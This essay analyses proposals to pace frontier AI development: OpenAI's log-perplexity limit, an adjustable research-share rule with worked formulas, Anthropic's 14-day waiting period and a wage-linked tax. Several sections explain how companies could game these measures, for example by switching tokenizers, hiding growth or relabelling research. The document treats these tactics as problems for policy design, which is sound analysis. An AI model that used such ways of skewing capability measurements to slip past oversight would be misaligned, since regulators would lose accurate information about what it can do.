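Pachocki proposes that developers commit to stay within a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants shared standards for testing such models and challenging the arguments for their safety before anyone uses them.

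He expects important new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not propose either figure as the limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. On 30 November OpenAI published another statement about keeping people in control of AI. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the industry's promises, that statement also contains no numeric threshold.

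A limit of this kind avoids the cycle at the chemical plant, because a trained model keeps its score when its developer stops pretraining larger ones. If every developer obeyed, they would reach an equilibrium in which they all waited just short of the limit. The pressure would shift to deciding whether the milestone had been met, because a developer that had waited for months would want to believe that its new monitoring method was good enough. Pachocki leaves open who would make that decision.

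### How a developer could change the score

A lower score means a more capable model, so a developer close to the limit would want a high score. The easiest way to raise it is to change the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The score is an average per token, and a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict.

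Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a model scores 0.68 on a text of 1,000 tokens, a total error of 680. A new tokenizer that divides the text into 970 tokens would raise the score to 680/970, or 0.701, if the total error stayed the same. The model would be back on the permitted side of the limit without being any less capable. This is gaming in the sense used for the chemical plant, but it would be hard to prove because developers also change tokenizers for ordinary technical reasons.

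O'Shei (2026) raises this problem as one of his objections in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*. An evaluator can fix it fairly easily by dividing the total error by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer. In the example, if the text had 4,000 bytes, the score would be 0.17 per byte with either tokenizer.

The choice of text is harder to standardise. Developers train on different mixtures of data, so a model trained on less code would score worse on OpenAI's sample even if it were just as good at biology. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. He chose it because OpenAI currently relies most on its figures for code. A company could lower its measured capability by postponing most of its training on code until after the official measurement.

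A shared limit would need a text sample that covers many subjects and no developer has seen. An outside evaluator could assemble one and keep it secret. If the sample leaked into the training data, the model would predict it too well and appear more capable than it is. Companies benefit from training on Chatbot Arena's test data, but under a perplexity limit a leak would work against the developer. A leak would still cause false alarms, and a company over the limit could falsely blame one.

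Log-perplexity also has an advantage over the tests of dangerous abilities that developers use now. It is calculated directly from the base model's probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on elicitation, refusals or how cheating is scored.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

The most serious weakness is that later training can make a model much more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. On his reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5.

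Pachocki's text gives no figure for GPT-5.2, so this comparison depends on the chart. A flat stretch before 2026 fits his remark that progress accelerated steeply that year, and Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the same chart as evidence that pretraining has not stopped improving. That is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading, which also includes large gains from GPT-5.3 onwards.

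The flat stretch may still be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from this code, total error would have fallen by 5% even though the score stayed at 0.91. That is a third of the way from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, so the correction could matter, but it would not make GPT-5.2 look like a new generation of base model. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that it is possible, since OpenAI admits its sample is small.

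If the reading is right, a limit set between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5 was already more capable than GPT-4.5. This error would have occurred without anyone gaming the rule. Training compute has a similar problem, since its link to ability is weakening.

A limit on pretraining would also encourage developers to put more effort into later training. Pachocki admits that technical progress can blur the line between the two stages, so a company might stop pretraining at 0.71, have the base model measured, and then continue training on similar text under another name. Evaluators could prevent this by measuring every later version too, but they still couldn't detect gains from reasoning, because chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower log-perplexity.

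### Where to put the limit

Even an accurate score doesn't show how dangerous a model is. Pachocki concedes that log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A committee choosing between limits of 0.72 and 0.70 would therefore have little evidence to guide it. At best, it could set the limit slightly beyond the best existing model and treat everything further as unexplored.

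Some of the text is also impossible to predict, so the score cannot reach 0, and nobody knows the lowest score possible. Suppose this floor is 0.50. Lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.70 then reduces the avoidable error from 0.26 to 0.20, or by 23%. If the floor is 0.65, the same step reduces the avoidable error from 0.11 to 0.05, or by 55%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger gains in ability as models approach the floor. If so, limits set at equal intervals would allow increasingly large gains in ability.

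### Reactions to the proposal

Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. According to Mowshowitz, Altman connected it with the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, in which they agreed to establish safety standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR considered perplexity a natural metric for limits under many forms of pacing, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. A commentator who writes as Tenobrus was not sure it was exactly the right metric, but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. This is a good argument. If a company finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, it can train a more capable model before it reaches a compute trigger, but a perplexity limit still applies at the same level of capability.

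The critics mostly repeat problems that Pachocki lists himself. PYMNTS reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores are not directly comparable. O'Shei adds that a score for predicting text cannot show what an AI agent will do once it has access to other software. He would rather test whether models complete tasks, respect the limits on their permissions and behave safely in isolated environments. Those tests measure dangerous behavior more directly, but they share the weaknesses of existing safety tests.

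Mowshowitz considers the metric highly useful even though it misses "at least half the picture". He doesn't mind if companies' scores are not comparable at first, because the path within one family of models matters most to begin with. Such scores are enough for transparency, but a shared limit requires scores that companies can compare, since a company that believes its rival's 0.72 is really 0.69 has little reason to respect its own limit. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that neither the essay nor TechCrunch's report on it describes any other developer agreeing. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic prefers tests of capabilities but has not named a specific metric.

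### Adjusting research to measured progress

A government could tighten or relax its rules as capabilities grow, instead of stopping developers at a fixed score. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed such a system for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Each company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The government would measure capabilities and use the results to adjust the two minimums.

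Companies would have to publish all code and outputs from the 25%, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to judge whether a project counted as safety research. A company that relabelled capability research as safety research would be giving it to its competitors. This would remove much of the incentive to relabel, though it could not stop a company from running research under a customer's name.

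The measurements could come from a combined index such as Epoch AI's, ideally with some private tests to make it harder to game. Outside evaluators would also test the companies' unreleased models. This would close the gap between public and internal models, which raised METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup.

An invented example shows how such a system might behave. Suppose one company's models gain 8x points on the index each quarter, where x is the share of its compute that goes to research. The government wants growth of 4 points, which requires a share of 0.5, so it sets

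next quarter's share = 0.5 − k × (measured growth − 4).

Here k is the strength of the response. If growth is 5 this quarter and k is 0.05, next quarter's share is 0.45, which produces growth of 3.6. The deviation from the goal changes from +1 to −0.4. In general, each quarter multiplies the deviation by −8k.

| Strength of response | Growth in five successive quarters | Change in the size of the deviation |
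|---|---|---|
| k = 0.05 | 5.00, 3.60, 4.16, 3.94, 4.03 | Shrinks by 60% each quarter |
| k = 0.12 | 5.00, 3.04, 4.92, 3.12, 4.85 | Shrinks by 4% each quarter |
| k = 0.15 | 5.00, 2.80, 5.44, 2.27, 6.07 | Widens by 20% each quarter |

The share cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, so with k = 0.15 the swings stop widening after about two years, when the company is alternating between quarters with no research and quarters with only research. Growth still averages 4 points, so an annual report would not show the swings. A strong response overshoots here because growth depends only on the share already in force. In monetary policy, the danger was a weak response, because current inflation depended on people's expectations about the future.

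Measurement errors make a strong response even worse. If an honest measurement is typically off by half a point, and the errors are independent from quarter to quarter, true growth typically misses the goal by 0.2 points with the weaker response (k = 0.05) and by 1.7 points with the stronger one (k = 0.12). An error of half a point would be optimistic, since even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only say that the company's models were improving somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before.

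### Misreporting under an adjustable limit

Now suppose the company hides a quarter of its growth, perhaps by testing its models half-heartedly or keeping its best model out of the measurement. The government sees only 0.75 of the true growth g. Growth settles where

g = 8 × (0.5 − k × (0.75g − 4)), so g = (4 + 32k) / (1 + 6k).

True growth settles at 4.31 points instead of 4 when k = 0.05, and at 4.56 when k = 0.12. Hiding the same fraction gives the company almost twice as much extra growth under the stronger response, for the same reason that the chemical plant games more when the stakes are higher. Misreporting also weakens the government's reaction, which makes the system steadier. With k = 0.15, an honest company ends up in the violent swings described above, while one that hides a quarter of its growth settles at 4.63. A badly tuned rule thus gives a company a second reason to misreport,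 since few businesses could plan around a research budget that alternates between full funding and none.

The government could change the formula so that it adjusts last quarter's share instead of always starting from 0.5:

next share = current share − k × (measured growth − 4).

Each quarter now multiplies an honest company's deviation by 1 − 8k, so growth returns to the goal for any k below 0.25. With k = 0.12, one quarter removes 96% of the deviation. But this rule keeps relaxing until measured growth reaches 4, and if the company hides 25% of its growth, true growth is 5.33 by then.

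| Rule | True growth if the company is honest | True growth if it hides a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from 0.5, k = 0.05 | 4.00 | 4.31 |
| Starts from 0.5, k = 0.12 | 4.00, very slowly | 4.56 |
| Adjusts the last share, k = 0.05 or 0.12 | 4.00 | 5.33 |

The rule that starts from 0.5 relies partly on the government's own belief that a share of 0.5 produces 4x growth, which protects the rule from false reports. If better methods raised growth to 12x, that belief would cause errors, and the rule that adjusts the last share would work better. Like a central bank, a regulator with its own model of what it regulates can rely less on numbers reported by others.

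Delay narrows the choice of k further. If testing takes so long that the government has to use growth from the quarter before last, the rule that adjusts the last share becomes unstable at k = 0.125 instead of 0.25. At k = 0.15, a deviation shrinks by 80% each quarter without the delay, but the swings grow by almost 10% each quarter with it. Thorough evaluations take longer, so they can make the rule less stable even as they make the measurement more accurate.

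This assumes that growth is proportional to the research share and that the company cannot save ideas from a slow quarter for a fast one. If it can save them, slow quarters will slow progress less than the formula would give.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Lifland and colleagues also offer a simpler option, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In November Dario Amodei proposed that American law require a shorter wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic would voluntarily start with 14 days and might extend this later.

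Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The company may use it immediately for safety and security work. Amodei describes this restriction and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments.

The rule depends on a date instead of a score, and its effect grows with the danger, which nobody has to measure. If a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does, a company that must use the old model for 14 days does work that would take about 9.3 days with the new one, so the wait delays it by about 4.7 days. If the new model would make research 10 times as fast, the wait delays the company by 12.6 days.

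| Waiting period | Time lost if the new model is 1.5 times as fast | Time lost if it is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 13 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 81 days |
| 9 months | 3 months | 8 months |

Losing 14 days changes little at present. It would matter much more if AI could build its own successor within weeks, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent. Some of the lost time may also not set the company back, if it would have spent the first two weeks testing the model anyway.

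Anthropic's rule and Amodei's proposed law still depend on capability measurements, because the first covers a model that "advances the frontier" and the second covers a "significantly more capable" one. A company could divide a large improvement into several updates, each too small for the rule to apply. Lifland and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the nine months to every model, however small the improvement. A law would also have to cover copies saved during training, because a nearly finished model could begin work on its successor before training officially ends.

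Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks the 14 days, logs which jobs used the new model, or publishes such a log, and that the company decides what counts as safety work. Both objections are fair. The exemption depends on the same judgement about a job's purpose that makes caps on research compute easy to evade. Amodei's proposal to require embedded evaluators by law could help with verification. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

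Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied. Outsiders can't see the original schedule, but Tech Trenches found a partial check in the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed in October, which disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic did postpone something.

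Amodei, who credits OpenAI for its work on perplexity, also includes a capability limit in his plan for legislation. He wants thresholds that block the training or deployment of more capable models unless safety and security have improved to match. His waiting period would therefore supplement a limit like Pachocki's, and it could slow AI's contribution to research while governments argue about how to measure capability.

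### A tax tied to wages

A rule can also use a number that no single developer controls. Choi and Connell propose an automation tax tied to wages. An AI company can retest its model or choose another tokenizer, but it can't set the wages of millions of people who work for other employers.

Suppose ten equally large developers together reduce wages by 5%, and the tax rises by one percentage point for each 1% that wages fall. A developer that halves its own contribution changes wages by 0.25% and lowers its tax rate by a quarter of a point. Because each developer's tax rate depends on what all ten do, a single developer gains little by gaming the metric or by automating less to lower the rate. The tax therefore discourages automation mainly through the rate itself, and barely through the prospect of lowering it.

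The tax could change gradually with wages, because a tax that switched on at a set wage level might cycle on and off like the strict regime at the chemical plant.

Wages are a poor measure of the dangers that concern Pachocki and Amodei. They change with interest rates, trade and oil prices, and employers may take years to adjust them after a new technology arrives. A model that one company uses only for its own research could greatly speed up AI development before it affected pay outside the industry. A tax tied to wages suits a government that worries about lost income, but that government would need a separate rule for models that can attack computer networks or build their own successors.
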